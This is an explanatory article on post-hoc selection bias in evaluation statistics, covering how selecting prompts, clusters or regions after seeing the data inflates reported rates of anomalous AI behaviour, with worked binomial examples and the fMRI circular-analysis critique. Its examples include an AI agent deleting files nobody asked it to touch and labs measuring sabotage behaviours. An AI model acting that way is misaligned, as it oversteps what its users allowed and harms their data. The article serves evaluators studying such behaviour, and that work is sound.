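# Post-hoc selection bias in reported rates of anomalous AI behaviour

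## What is post-hoc selection, and which rate is being reported?

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models with prompts or staged situations, partly to find anomalous behaviour, meaning any output or action that departs from what they expect or permit. For instance, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) might delete files that nobody asked it to touch. People who find such behaviour usually want to say how common it is, and sometimes that it is too common to be chance.

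Post-hoc selection means choosing, after seeing the data, which cases, groups or measures to report. If researchers then calculate the reported number from the same data, it tends to be too high, and a test of its statistical significance can be invalid. This error is usually called circular analysis or double dipping.

### Runs, transcripts, judges and rates

A run is one execution of a model on a prompt or scenario. Its transcript records the output and any reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results. A judge, human or machine, decides whether the transcript shows the behaviour. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a judge a "grader". An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat runs and count the outcomes.

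A rate is the count divided by the number of cases in a population. Most of the confusion over rates of anomalous behaviour comes from not stating which population was used.

In an invented example, an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts. A judge reads them all without error and finds that 12 are anomalous. The evaluator then uses a clustering algorithm to group similar transcripts. One cluster contains 15 transcripts, of which 9 are anomalous.

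| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 12 of 10,000 | How common is the behaviour in the whole set? |
| 60% | 9 of 15 | How common is it inside this cluster? |
| 75% | 9 of 12 | What share of the anomalies fell in this cluster? |
| 0.03% | 3 of 9,985 | How common is it outside the cluster? |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, but a summary without the denominator, such as "the model deleted files in 60% of cases", is misleading. A reader who takes 60% as the model's general rate will expect 6,000 anomalies in the next 10,000 transcripts, rather than the 12 or so expected from the evaluator's own data. A reader who sees only the 0.12% may instead assume that the anomaly is a rare glitch spread evenly over all uses, and miss that one kind of request may bring it on often.

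Neither figure necessarily applies to ordinary use. If the evaluator wrote the 10,000 prompts to provoke misbehaviour, the public will probably encounter it less than 0.12% of the time. The 60% has a further problem, which depends on what the algorithm compared. If it compared the model's replies, then it grouped the nine transcripts in which the model deletes files partly because of the deletions. Nobody could tell whether a new prompt belongs to the cluster before running it, so the 60% can't be used to predict what the model will do. If the algorithm compared only the prompts, and all 15 ask the model to free up disk space, then the 60% is at least the rate for a kind of request that an evaluator could test again.

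Careful reports add a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, commonly 95%. For 12 in 10,000 the interval is about 0.06% to 0.21%, and for 9 in 15 it is about 32% to 84%. The second interval is wide because 15 is a small sample, but it does not account for the cluster having drawn the evaluator's attention. Even without this complication, readers tend to trust confidence intervals too much. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain the interval is to contain the true value.

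### Three claims that selection affects differently

The evaluator could use these 12 anomalies to argue that the behaviour exists, that it occurs at a certain rate, or that it is more common in one group than elsewhere.

One genuine transcript is enough to show that the behaviour exists. It hardly matters how the evaluator found it, and a determined, biased search is sensible. The main danger is false positives from the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one transcript in a thousand will flag about ten in 10,000 even if the model never misbehaves, so someone has to check the flagged cases.

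Finding a behaviour once is poor evidence of how often it occurs, because a long enough search turns up rare behaviours. At a true rate of 0.12%, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is about 11% in 100 runs, about 70% in 1,000, and close to certain in 10,000. Anthropic's guide describes the same effect for successes, using a measure called pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it rises with k even though the agent is no better at any single attempt.

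A single case does not establish a pattern either. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish failure cases, which are noteworthy instances, from failure modes, which are predictive relationships between inputs and outputs. They argue that anecdotes do not imply a failure mode.

A claim about the rate is safe if selection affected neither the count nor the denominator. The 0.12% meets that condition, since the judge read every transcript and the evaluator reported the total. The 60% does not, because the evaluator noticed this cluster for its high number of anomalies. That number could reflect a high underlying rate, a few extra anomalies by chance, or both.

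*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), a review of statistical methods for questions that researchers formed by looking at the data, describes the simplest version of this problem. A researcher measures many candidates, each measurement being the candidate's true value plus random noise, and picks the candidate with the highest measurement. Noise that raises a candidate's measurement also makes it more likely to be picked, so the winner's measurement is too high on average, a bias known as the winner's curse. The bias is largest when the candidates' true values hardly differ. It nearly vanishes when one true value is far above the rest, because noise then rarely changes which candidate is picked.

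The disk-space cluster could be a strong winner. If the algorithm compared only prompts, luck alone is unlikely to explain nine anomalies in 15 transcripts against three in the other 9,985. But the true rate for such prompts might be 25% or 55%, and estimating it requires transcripts other than the ones that drew attention to the cluster.

The claim that the behaviour is more common in the cluster than elsewhere usually comes with a significance test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, which assumes that the effect is absent. Here, that means anomalies are no more common inside the cluster than outside it. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error. Madras and colleagues formally require that, when the null hypothesis is true, P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every threshold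 α between 0 and 1. An analyst who rejects at 5% should therefore make a Type I error at most 5% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. One of their example null hypotheses is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time.

If someone had marked 15 of the 10,000 transcripts at random before any judging, the chance that 9 or more of the 12 anomalies would fall among them would be less than one in a trillion trillion. But these 15 were put together by an algorithm that groups similar replies, and it would tend to put nine look-alike transcripts in one place whatever the prompts had been. The tiny p-value therefore rules out a random draw, but it doesn't show whether anything about the prompts causes the behaviour.

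Groups that an analyst defines by hand can mislead in the same way. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers compare the firing rate of a population of neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall difference. They notice that some neurons sped up and others slowed down, so they split the neurons by their initial activity and get a significant result. But neurons whose first reading was low by chance would tend to show a rise at the second reading even without the manipulation.

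### Distorted numbers and selective publication

An inflated estimate and an invalid test are separate faults, though one act of selection often causes both. An inflated estimate gets the size of the rate wrong. If the true rate for disk-space prompts is 25%, then 60% is far too high, even though the behaviour really is more common there than elsewhere. An invalid test no longer has its stated error rate, so a reader can't tell whether the p-value reflects a real difference or the search. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

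In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) distinguish both faults from selectively reporting accurate results. They compare selective reporting to including only some of one's photographs in a report, and double dipping to retouching the photographs. They add that retouching suggests intent, whereas most circular analyses in their field are inadvertent.

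If a laboratory measures ten behaviours, each on fresh runs (new runs made after fixing the prompts and the definition of the behaviour), and publishes only the three that concern sabotage, each published rate is sound, but the overall picture of the model may be badly skewed. Readers cannot detect this from the three rates alone, because they also need the list of the other seven behaviours.

The separation is less clean if the laboratory publishes the three highest rates, because the measurements then determine what is published and the winner's curse returns. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, a review of publication practice in economics, lists biased estimates and poorer coverage by confidence intervals among the effects of selecting findings for significance or surprise. *Improving the replicability of results from a single psychological experiment* (2020) also treats the two problems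 separately, proposing one remedy for highlighting a few results without accounting for the comparisons they came from, and another for the file-drawer effect, the tendency to publish only statistically significant results.

### An old warning

Neufeld and colleagues trace concern about double dipping back to at least the 1940s. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans wrote that "we constantly take hints from the data regarding the choice of hypotheses" and then test those hypotheses on the same data, although the practice is known to affect how much confidence the test deserves. In 1992 the statistician Leo Breiman called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". Other papers give different dates. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) attributes a nearly identical phrase to a 2001 work by Breiman, and *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) cites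 a 1940 paper by Hotelling among its sources on how the standard guarantees fail.

The practice continued despite the warnings. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found that it was common in brain-imaging papers in leading journals. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that statisticians may be to blame. They cite Kuchibhotla's observation that introductory textbooks routinely teach p-values for regression coefficients while encouraging students to choose the model's variables by trial and error, without stressing that doing so invalidates the p-values.

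The term "selective inference" can refer to either the problem or its remedy. In a 2020 article summarised by Schifano (2021) in *Paper of the Month*, Yoav Benjamini uses it for the harmful habit of focusing inference on findings that turned out to be of interest. Neufeld and colleagues use it for tests and intervals whose error rates account for the question having been chosen using the data.

### Searching and measuring

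Evaluators still have to search for anomalies, because they cannot list in advance every odd thing a model might do. Neufeld and colleagues quote John Tukey's 1969 defence of exploration against an exclusive concern with confirmation: "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" Anthropic's guide advises teams to begin a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is a good way to notice whether old faults persist, but the share of those tasks that a model fails is not an estimate of how often it fails its users.

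The error is to measure a pattern on the same data that were searched to find it. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) divides an analysis into a selection stage, which determines what questions to ask, and an inference stage, which answers them. Data from the selection stage are discovery data, and data that played no part in finding or defining the pattern are held-out data. Ordinary estimates and tests should use held-out data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe discovery data as "used up" in producing a specific hypothesis to test, but they allow a test on the same data if it accounts for the whole search. This requires calculating how often pure noise, searched in the same way, would yield an effect at least as strong.

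Some writers think a blanket rule against reusing data is too broad. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that the same data set may both suggest a hypothesis and test it, as long as the result that suggests the hypothesis is independent of the result that tests it. The reasoning is circular only when the same result is used both as the reason for the hypothesis and as additional support for it. Mayo (2014), a philosopher of statistics, likewise does not object to reuse itself, but asks whether it changes how strongly the fit between data and hypothesis counts as evidence. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also permit same-data analysis whenever the test is independent of the selection under the null hypothesis.

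The 2023 paper goes further and claims that double dipping can spoil theoretical inferences but does not inflate Type I error rates. That is hard to accept when researchers search the data first and then test their most striking result, because they will reject true null hypotheses more often than the significance threshold allows.

The dispute does not affect the cluster of 15, whose 60% rate is circular even on the narrow definition. The evaluator picked out the cluster because of its nine anomalies, then used the same nine as the numerator of the rate. If the evaluator had instead chosen disk-space prompts for their topic, before any judge had read a reply, the anomalies would have had no part in the choice, and an ordinary test on those 15 transcripts would be sound.

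## How much can selection inflate a rate or its significance?

An evaluator who tries enough prompts will find some that look dangerous, even if all of them have the same underlying rate of anomalous behaviour. The binomial distribution gives the expected number of these prompts and how dangerous they will look.

### A thousand identical prompts

Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a true anomaly rate of 2%, and each gets 10 independent runs. The chance that a prompt shows exactly k anomalies is C(10, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 10 runs are anomalous. Multiplying this chance by 1,000 gives the expected number of prompts with k anomalies.

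| Anomalies in 10 runs | Apparent rate | Chance for one prompt | Expected prompts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8171 | 817 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1667 | 167 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.0153 | 15 |
| 3 or more | 30% or more | 0.0009 | 0.9 |

About 16 prompts will show at least two anomalies, an apparent rate of 20% or more. Their average apparent rate is 20.6%, about ten times the true rate. An evaluator who sorts the prompts by number of anomalies will see these 16 first, and may well find something that several of them have in common.

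Selection also makes the significance test misleading. If the evaluator had named one prompt in advance and it had then shown three or more anomalies, the p-value against a true rate of 2% would be 0.00086, which is strong evidence. But if all 1,000 prompts have a true rate of 2%, the chance that none reaches three is (1 − 0.00086)^1,000, or about 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one does. Without a correction for the number of prompts examined, a p-value of 0.0009 is therefore weak evidence here.

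### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

If the evaluator runs the same 16 prompts another 10 times each, those 160 runs should produce about three anomalies, compared with 33 the first time. The first count was high because the evaluator kept only the prompts that happened to produce many anomalies, and the new runs are not selected in this way.

This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described over a century ago when he found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, explains it by treating each measurement as a true score plus an error. Across a whole group the errors tend to cancel, so the average measurement is close to the average true score. In a subgroup chosen for extreme measurements they don't cancel, because members were more likely to be chosen if their errors made their measurements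 more extreme.

Shanks gives a formula for the size of the effect. If two measurements have a correlation of r, and each is expressed in standard deviations from its own mean, the expected second value is r times the first. In one of his simulations, with a correlation of 0.28, the lowest-scoring quarter of participants averaged 1.31 standard deviations below the mean on one measure but only 0.34 below on the other. For the 1,000 identical prompts, r is zero because a prompt's first count doesn't predict its second, so the selected prompts' expected rate returns to 2%.

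A developer can easily mistake this drop for the effect of a fix. Suppose the developer retrains the model to handle the 16 worst prompts, reruns them and sees the anomaly rate drop from about 21% to 2%. The rate would have dropped by the same amount even if the retraining had done nothing. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes this mistake in medical programmes that enrol people with extreme readings and have no equivalent comparison group.

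The low end of the list is misleading too. Another 10 runs of each of the 817 prompts with no anomalies would produce about 163 anomalies. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of this kind in Qwen3-8B, a language model that was deliberately given no further training. The model had failed 25 competition mathematics problems in all 128 attempts at each. In another 128 attempts at each, it solved seven of them, once each. A common measure of "newly acquired" ability, the share of previously unsolved problems that a model now solves, would have been 28%, although the model had not changed. The figure averaged 17.6% across 110 such comparisons of the model with itself. As Xu, Yan and colleagues point out, zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The same bound applies to a prompt that has produced no anomalies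 in 128 runs.

The winner's curse is the same effect, expressed as the amount by which the first reading was too high. An evaluator who publishes that reading without taking a second will not notice it.

### Splitting one population in two

Selection can also create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose a judge scores 100 transcripts for hostility, and the scores come from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst splits the transcripts at the median score and compares the "hostile" half with the "mild" half.

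The upper half of a normal distribution averages √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations above the mean, and the lower half averages the same distance below, so the gap between the halves is about 1.6 standard deviations. The split also reduces the standard deviation within each half from 1 to √(1 − 2/π), or 0.60. The t statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, 0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.12, which gives about 13. A t of 2 is enough for significance at the 5% level, and a t of 13 has a p-value below one in a billion billion. If the analyst had split the transcripts in half at random, the typical gap would have been about 0.16 standard deviations, and t would have exceeded 2 about one time in 20.

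More data make this worse. With 10,000 transcripts, the t statistic rises to about 132 because the standard error shrinks while the gap stays at 1.6. By contrast, the overstated rate of a selected prompt shrinks as the evaluator adds runs.

Nobody would publish a median split of this kind as a discovery, because the circularity is too obvious. Clusters also differ by construction, but the circularity is harder to see. Clustering can also produce a larger gap, because the algorithm can split the data in many directions rather than along one fixed scale. Analysts usually represent a text as hundreds of numbers, and in that many dimensions pure noise always varies more in some directions than in others by chance. For 100 points with 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, random matrix theory gives a standard deviation of about 2 along the direction of greatest variation.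 A median split along that direction produces a gap of about 3.2 instead of 1.6.

Selection can invalidate a significance test even when the data have only two features. Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, drew 100 points with two features from a single population and used a standard algorithm to divide them into three clusters, whose averages were clearly separate. They repeated this 2,000 times, each time applying a classical test to a randomly chosen pair of clusters, and the test rejected the true null hypothesis far too often. The test compares the observed gap between averages with the gaps expected between groups fixed in advance, but the algorithm chose these groups using the same data. Testing for differences between such clusters therefore requires a different reference distribution.

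If an evaluator clusters replies and then reports that two clusters differ significantly in tone, the p-value is no evidence that the model has two modes of behaviour, because it would have been tiny even if the model had only one.

### What makes the bias large or small

The next table gives the average apparent rate of the prompt with the highest reading. All prompts in a row have the same true rate, so any excess over that rate is luck.

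| Prompts | Runs each | True rate | Average highest reading | Reading ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 26% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 7.8% | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 3.6% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 2% | 19% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2% | 33% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 10% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 67% | 3.3 |

Of the things an evaluator can control, the number of runs per prompt matters most. Increasing it from 10 to 1,000 cuts the excess from 24 percentage points to 1.6. Adding prompts raises the highest reading only slowly. If an evaluator cuts the list from 1,000 prompts to 100 and runs each one ten times as often, the total number of runs stays the same and both changes reduce the excess.

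Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that combines several of these influences. When measurement noise and true values both follow normal distributions, and the noise is independent across candidates, the best-looking candidate's expected overstatement is κ × e² / √(s² + e²). Here e is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of the true values, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of candidates. κ is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16, and only 3.24 for 1,000. If all candidates are equally good, s is zero and the overstatement is κ × e. In that case, halving the overstatement takes four times as many runs, because e falls with the square root of the number of runs.

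This formula underestimates the inflation for rare behaviours, because a count with a low expected value has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. For 1,000 prompts at 2% with 10 runs each, κ × e predicts an excess of 14 points, but the exact figure is 24. With 1,000 runs each, the two nearly agree, at 1.4 and 1.6. Rarity also increases the ratio of the observed rate to the true rate, because one anomaly in 10 runs gives an observed rate of 10% whether the true rate is 2% or 0.1%.

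Hu and Tang tested these ideas on language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a fixed set of test items. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These figures reflect many rounds of selection on the same items, so they don't directly test the one-round formula. In the first round, where the formula's assumptions fit best, the kept versions overstated their gains by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items. A version of the statistical model that accounts for the acceptance rule predicted 9.0. In individual settings, the predicted and observed values matched much less closely.

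Public leaderboards have far more items, and the bias in their top scores is smaller. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias at between 0.09 and 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points for two leaders tied at 79.2%. That is small relative to the score, but larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record in 2025.

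A stricter threshold for reporting lets fewer prompts through but overstates their rates more. Among the 1,000 prompts with a true rate of 2%, the average apparent rate is 11% for those with at least one anomaly, 21% for those with at least two, and 30% for those with at least three. Reporting above a threshold creates bias even when there is only one candidate. An evaluator who runs a single prompt 10 times, and mentions it only if something goes wrong, will report 11% on average when the true rate is 2%.

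### When some prompts really are worse

In the examples so far, every prompt had the same true rate, so the differences that selection picked out were all due to chance. Real prompts have different true rates. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the probability that a given query elicits a given harmful behaviour, using large sets of machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Many queries had a small but non-zero probability, often below 1%, and the few with the highest probabilities frequently accounted for much of the total risk. In most of their misuse experiments, they chose a specific harmful output and read its probability directly from the model instead of counting runs. This removes run-to-run luck from the ranking, but the chosen output is only a stand-in for the behaviour.

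Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 prompts have a true rate of 1% and the other 50 have a true rate of 20%. The overall rate is still about 2%. After 10 runs each, about 35 prompts will show two or more anomalies, and about 31 of those will be among the bad 50. The search works well, though it misses about 19 bad prompts. But the 35 selected prompts have an average apparent rate of 27% and an average true rate of 18%, so the published rate would be about 50% too high.

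Regression to the mean is now only partial, since the selected prompts' rate would fall from 27% to 18% in a second set of runs, not to 2%. It is partial because the first and second sets of runs are correlated. The correlation equals the variance of the true rates divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. It is about 0.50 for these prompts with 10 runs each, and would be about 0.91 with 100 runs each. Shanks's formula predicts that the selected prompts' rate would fall to about 14%. The exact answer of 18% is higher because a straight-line prediction fits two sharply separate groups badly.

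With a stricter threshold, the evaluator is now more likely to be right that a selected prompt is bad, but overestimates its anomaly rate by more. About six prompts will show four or more anomalies, and practically all of them will be genuinely bad. Their average apparent rate is 43%, more than twice their true rate of 20%.

Statisticians know the same pattern from underpowered experiments, where power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. In simulations described in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, the true difference between two groups was always 1.0, but the average estimate among significant results was about 1.4 when power was 0.46 and about 1.8 when power was 0.22. *The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* reports a similar pattern in real data. Researchers repeatedly drew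 smaller samples from one large set of patients and measured how much of a deficit the brain damage explained. Among significant samples, the average was 26% with 30 patients and 11% with 360. A stricter significance threshold made the overstatement in small samples worse.

In a small sample, only a large apparent effect can reach significance, so its size is weak evidence of the true effect's size. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that an effect must be strong because it reached significance in so few runs. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls this the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy, a name it attributes to Loken and Gelman.

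Variation between prompts does not always shrink the winner's curse, because the overall spread of true rates matters less than the gap between the highest rate and those just below it, relative to the noise. In the example with 50 bad prompts, the highest reading averages 51%, which is 31 points above their true rate, because all 50 are equally bad and noise determines which one reads highest. If instead a single prompt had a true rate of 80% and the rest were at 2%, the highest reading would average 80% and would almost always come from that prompt.

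In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the apparent winner contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate was really better than another, 78% of the time with a moderate signal, and 89% of the time with a strong signal. For the difference between two clusters, the corresponding figures were 37%, 86% and 91%. An evaluator cannot assume that the signal is strong, because the evidence for that usually comes from the same selected data.

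The size of the bias also depends on what the reading is supposed to estimate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error relative to the selected option's true value from the error relative to the truly best option's. For anomalies, the highest reading might be used to estimate the rate for the prompt the evaluator flagged or for the worst prompt in the set. These rates differ when chance gives the highest reading to a prompt that isn't the worst. The reading then overstates the flagged prompt's rate by more than it overstates the worst prompt's, by exactly the gap between the two true rates.

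### Selection that leaves a test valid

Selecting cases does not invalidate a test if the selection is independent of the test under the null hypothesis, a condition stated by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. *Identifying significant gene‐environment interactions using a combination of screening testing* cites Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber for the same condition.

A simulation in epidemiology shows how selection can inflate both a rate and its significance. In *The Association Between Childhood Leukemia and Population Mixing*, Berrie, Ellison and colleagues (2018) examined a long-running hypothesis that leukaemia is more common where newcomers move into isolated communities. Many studies of this hypothesis had begun with areas already known for a high number of cases. Berrie and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data sets, modelled on an English region with 532 small areas. The number of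 cases in each area depended only on the number of children, with a true incidence of 2 per 10,000 everywhere. They then picked 16 areas in various ways and tested whether incidence there differed from the national rate.

When they picked areas by low population density, high inward migration or both, the test's Type I error rate was 2.8% to 3.7%, close to the 3.5% for areas picked at random. When they used high incidence as a criterion, the error rate was between 18% and 99%, and the estimated incidence could reach 8 per 10,000. Even this selection was mild, because each criterion removed only the lower-ranked half of the remaining areas, and they then picked the 16 areas at random from those left.

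Genetics researchers deliberately use harmless selection to reduce the number of tests. The software described in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* drops genes with low average activity across all samples before testing whether activity differs between two conditions. *Filtering, FDR and power* compares several filters on simulated data. Filters based on a gene's overall signal or variance left the p-values of true null hypotheses approximately uniform, as they should be. A filter based on the difference between the conditions distorted them, even when it removed only 10% of the genes.

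The same idea applies to comparing two models. Suppose an evaluator runs each model 10 times on each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the prompts that produced at least two anomalies across the 20 runs. If the models are equally prone to misbehave on every prompt, each anomaly is equally likely to have come from either model. The total therefore carries no information about which model is worse, and the evaluator can fairly count how many of the kept prompts came out worse for each. But the rates on those prompts are inflated. If both models have a true rate of 2%, about 60 prompts are kept, and each model appears to misbehave on them about 11% of the time. If the evaluator had instead kept the prompts on which the first model did worse than the second, the comparison would be circular too.

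## What did the neuroimaging critique of circular analysis find?

Brain-imaging researchers face the same selection problem as AI evaluators, on a larger scale. They measure activity at perhaps 100,000 places in the brain, search for the few that respond to something, and report how strongly those few respond. In 2009 two groups showed that many published papers had used the same measurements to search and to report. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reproduced the error in random data. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues traced a set of implausibly strong results to this error.

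### Voxels, contrasts and regions of interest

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses the oxygen level of the blood as a sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small, roughly cubic volumes called voxels and usually takes a new image every two or three seconds. Each image contains 40,000 to 500,000 voxels.

Almost any task engages most of the brain, so a voxel's activity during a single task is hard to interpret. Researchers instead compare its activity during two tasks, such as reading words and looking at meaningless patterns, and call the difference a contrast.

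To get one number out of thousands, researchers average over a region of interest (ROI), a set of voxels that they choose by anatomy or by function. Noise in the activity data can't affect an anatomical choice, such as every voxel in the amygdala, but it does affect a functional choice, such as every voxel with a large enough contrast. If researchers then measure the same contrast in a functional ROI on the same data, the winner's curse applies.

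Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked every fMRI paper published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Of these 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, or "non-independent selective analysis". Another 14% described their methods too briefly for anyone to tell.

The 42% includes any paper with a faulty analysis, even if that analysis was a side issue, so it is not the share of papers with wrong conclusions. Nobody could know how large the distortion was without reanalysing the data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all of these papers were wrong in their main claims.

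### Decoding a task from random numbers

Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated circular analysis on real data by decoding brain activity, which means guessing from its pattern what a person was seeing or doing. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects from different categories, judging in one task whether the object was animate and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers then tried to decode both the category and the task from voxels in the inferior temporal cortex.

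The researchers first used all the scanning runs to select every voxel in which any two conditions differed at p < 0.001. They then used the odd-numbered runs for training and the even-numbered runs for testing. For each pair of conditions, they gave a test pattern the label of whichever training pattern it resembled more. Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

They repeated the analysis on numbers from a random generator, and then repeated both versions with voxels chosen without the test data.

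| What they decoded | Voxels chosen using all the data | Voxels chosen using independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Object category, real data | above 90% | about 75% |
| Task, real data | above 90% | chance |
| Either one, random numbers | equivalent to the real data | chance |

The circular analysis gave about the same figure for a real effect (category), an effect that the corrected analysis did not detect (task), and pure noise, so a reader who saw only those figures could not have told the three apart.

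Dividing the scanning runs into odd and even did not prevent selection bias, because the voxels had already passed a test that used the even runs. They therefore tended to be voxels whose noise happened to agree across both halves.

An evaluator can make this mistake with the 1,000 identical prompts from the previous section, each run 10 times with a true anomaly rate of 2%. Suppose the evaluator keeps the 16 or so prompts with at least two anomalies, and then divides each prompt's runs into odd and even. The expected rate is 20.6% in both halves, because the selection used both equally. The even runs seem to confirm the odd runs, but another 10 runs of each selected prompt would give about 2%.

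Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that no one in their field would test a classifier on the data used to train it. With 100 data points in 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can always separate two groups perfectly, even if both come from the same distribution. Training a linear classifier means giving each voxel a weight, and selecting voxels means giving each one a weight of 1 or 0. Selection is therefore a crude form of training, so it also has to use different data from the test.

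### A correct search can still spoil the next test

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also simulated a search that used a proper correction and found a region that was really there. They did this because the decoding result could have come from a lax threshold. A threshold of p < 0.001 without correction lets many false voxels through.

The simulated brain had 18,000 voxels and 200 time points. A block of 100 voxels was equally active during conditions A and B, and inactive during C and D. After noise was added and the result was smoothed, the data were searched for clusters of voxels that were more active in A than in D. A minimum cluster size kept the chance of any false cluster below 5%. The search correctly highlighted the active block.

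They then used the same data to compare A with B inside the region they had found. The true difference was zero, so a one-sided test at the 0.05 level should have been significant in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20. At the 0.01 level, it was significant in 9 rather than about 1.

The bias came from voxels at the edge of the region. These were more likely to be included if noise had raised their activity in A, while noise in B did not affect which voxels were selected. The average for A was therefore too high, and A appeared to exceed B. The search was a valid test of whether the region responded more to A than to D, but it biased the later comparison of A with B.

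A similar bias could arise when an evaluator looks for prompts on which a new model misbehaves more than a control model. The evaluator may be right that such prompts exist. But if the evaluator reuses the same runs of the new model to compare it with its predecessor on those prompts, the new model will tend to look worse than it is.

### The remedies

Kriegeskorte and colleagues advise researchers to ask first whether they need to select anything. They can analyse every location in the brain in the same way and report all the results, using a significance threshold that accounts for the number of tests. This avoids selection because nobody singles out a few voxels for a further measurement on the same data. An evaluator could likewise report the rate for every prompt category. But a reader who picks out the highest rate in the list and takes it at face value is again subject to the winner's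 curse.

If researchers need a region of interest, the simplest remedy is to test it on independent, held-out data. They can then use the discovery data to select the region in any way, even by searching for the effect they will test on the held-out data. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by repeating the split so that each part serves in turn as test data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that researchers must redo the selection from scratch for each split.

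Alternatively, researchers can use all the data for both selection and testing if they select by a statistic that is inherently independent of the test, as in the previous section's comparison of two models. For example, they might choose voxels with a high total response to A and B, then test the difference between A and B. These contrasts are orthogonal because their weights on A and B are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the products of the matching weights add up to 1 − 1 = 0.

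Even with orthogonal weights, independence depends on how much noise each condition carries. Suppose the averages for A and B rest on n_A and n_B measurements, each with independent noise of variance σ². The covariance between the errors in the sum and in the difference is then σ²/n_A − σ²/n_B, which is zero only if n_A equals n_B. If A has more measurements, B's average is noisier. A voxel's high total is then probably due to upward noise in B, which makes the difference A − B too low. In fMRI, correlation between successive time points can cause a small bias even when n_A equals n_B.

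The bias can be large when evaluators compare rare behaviours. Suppose two models both have a true anomaly rate of 2% on each of 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator runs model A 100 times per prompt but model B only 10 times. The evaluator keeps the prompts on which the two observed rates add up to at least 10%. One anomaly from model B reaches that total, but model A alone would need ten. About 183 prompts pass, nearly all because of model B. On those prompts, the observed anomaly rate is 10.9% for model B and 2.0% for model A.

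Researchers who can neither divide the data nor show independence can work out how the selection affects the result, perhaps by simulation, although in 2009 Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no example of this in their field. As a last resort, researchers can publish the result clearly labelled as circular.

### Correlations that were too high

Vul and colleagues were puzzled that papers on emotion and personality were reporting correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and questionnaire scores. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and distress at social rejection. Another reported 0.96 between activity in a visual area and proneness to anxiety.

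These values seemed too high because both measurements are noisy. A measure's reliability is roughly its correlation with itself across repeated measurements. The expected correlation between two measures is the correlation between the underlying traits multiplied by the square root of the product of the measures' reliabilities. Vul and colleagues put reliability at about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if brain activity and personality were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between the measures would be only about 0.74.

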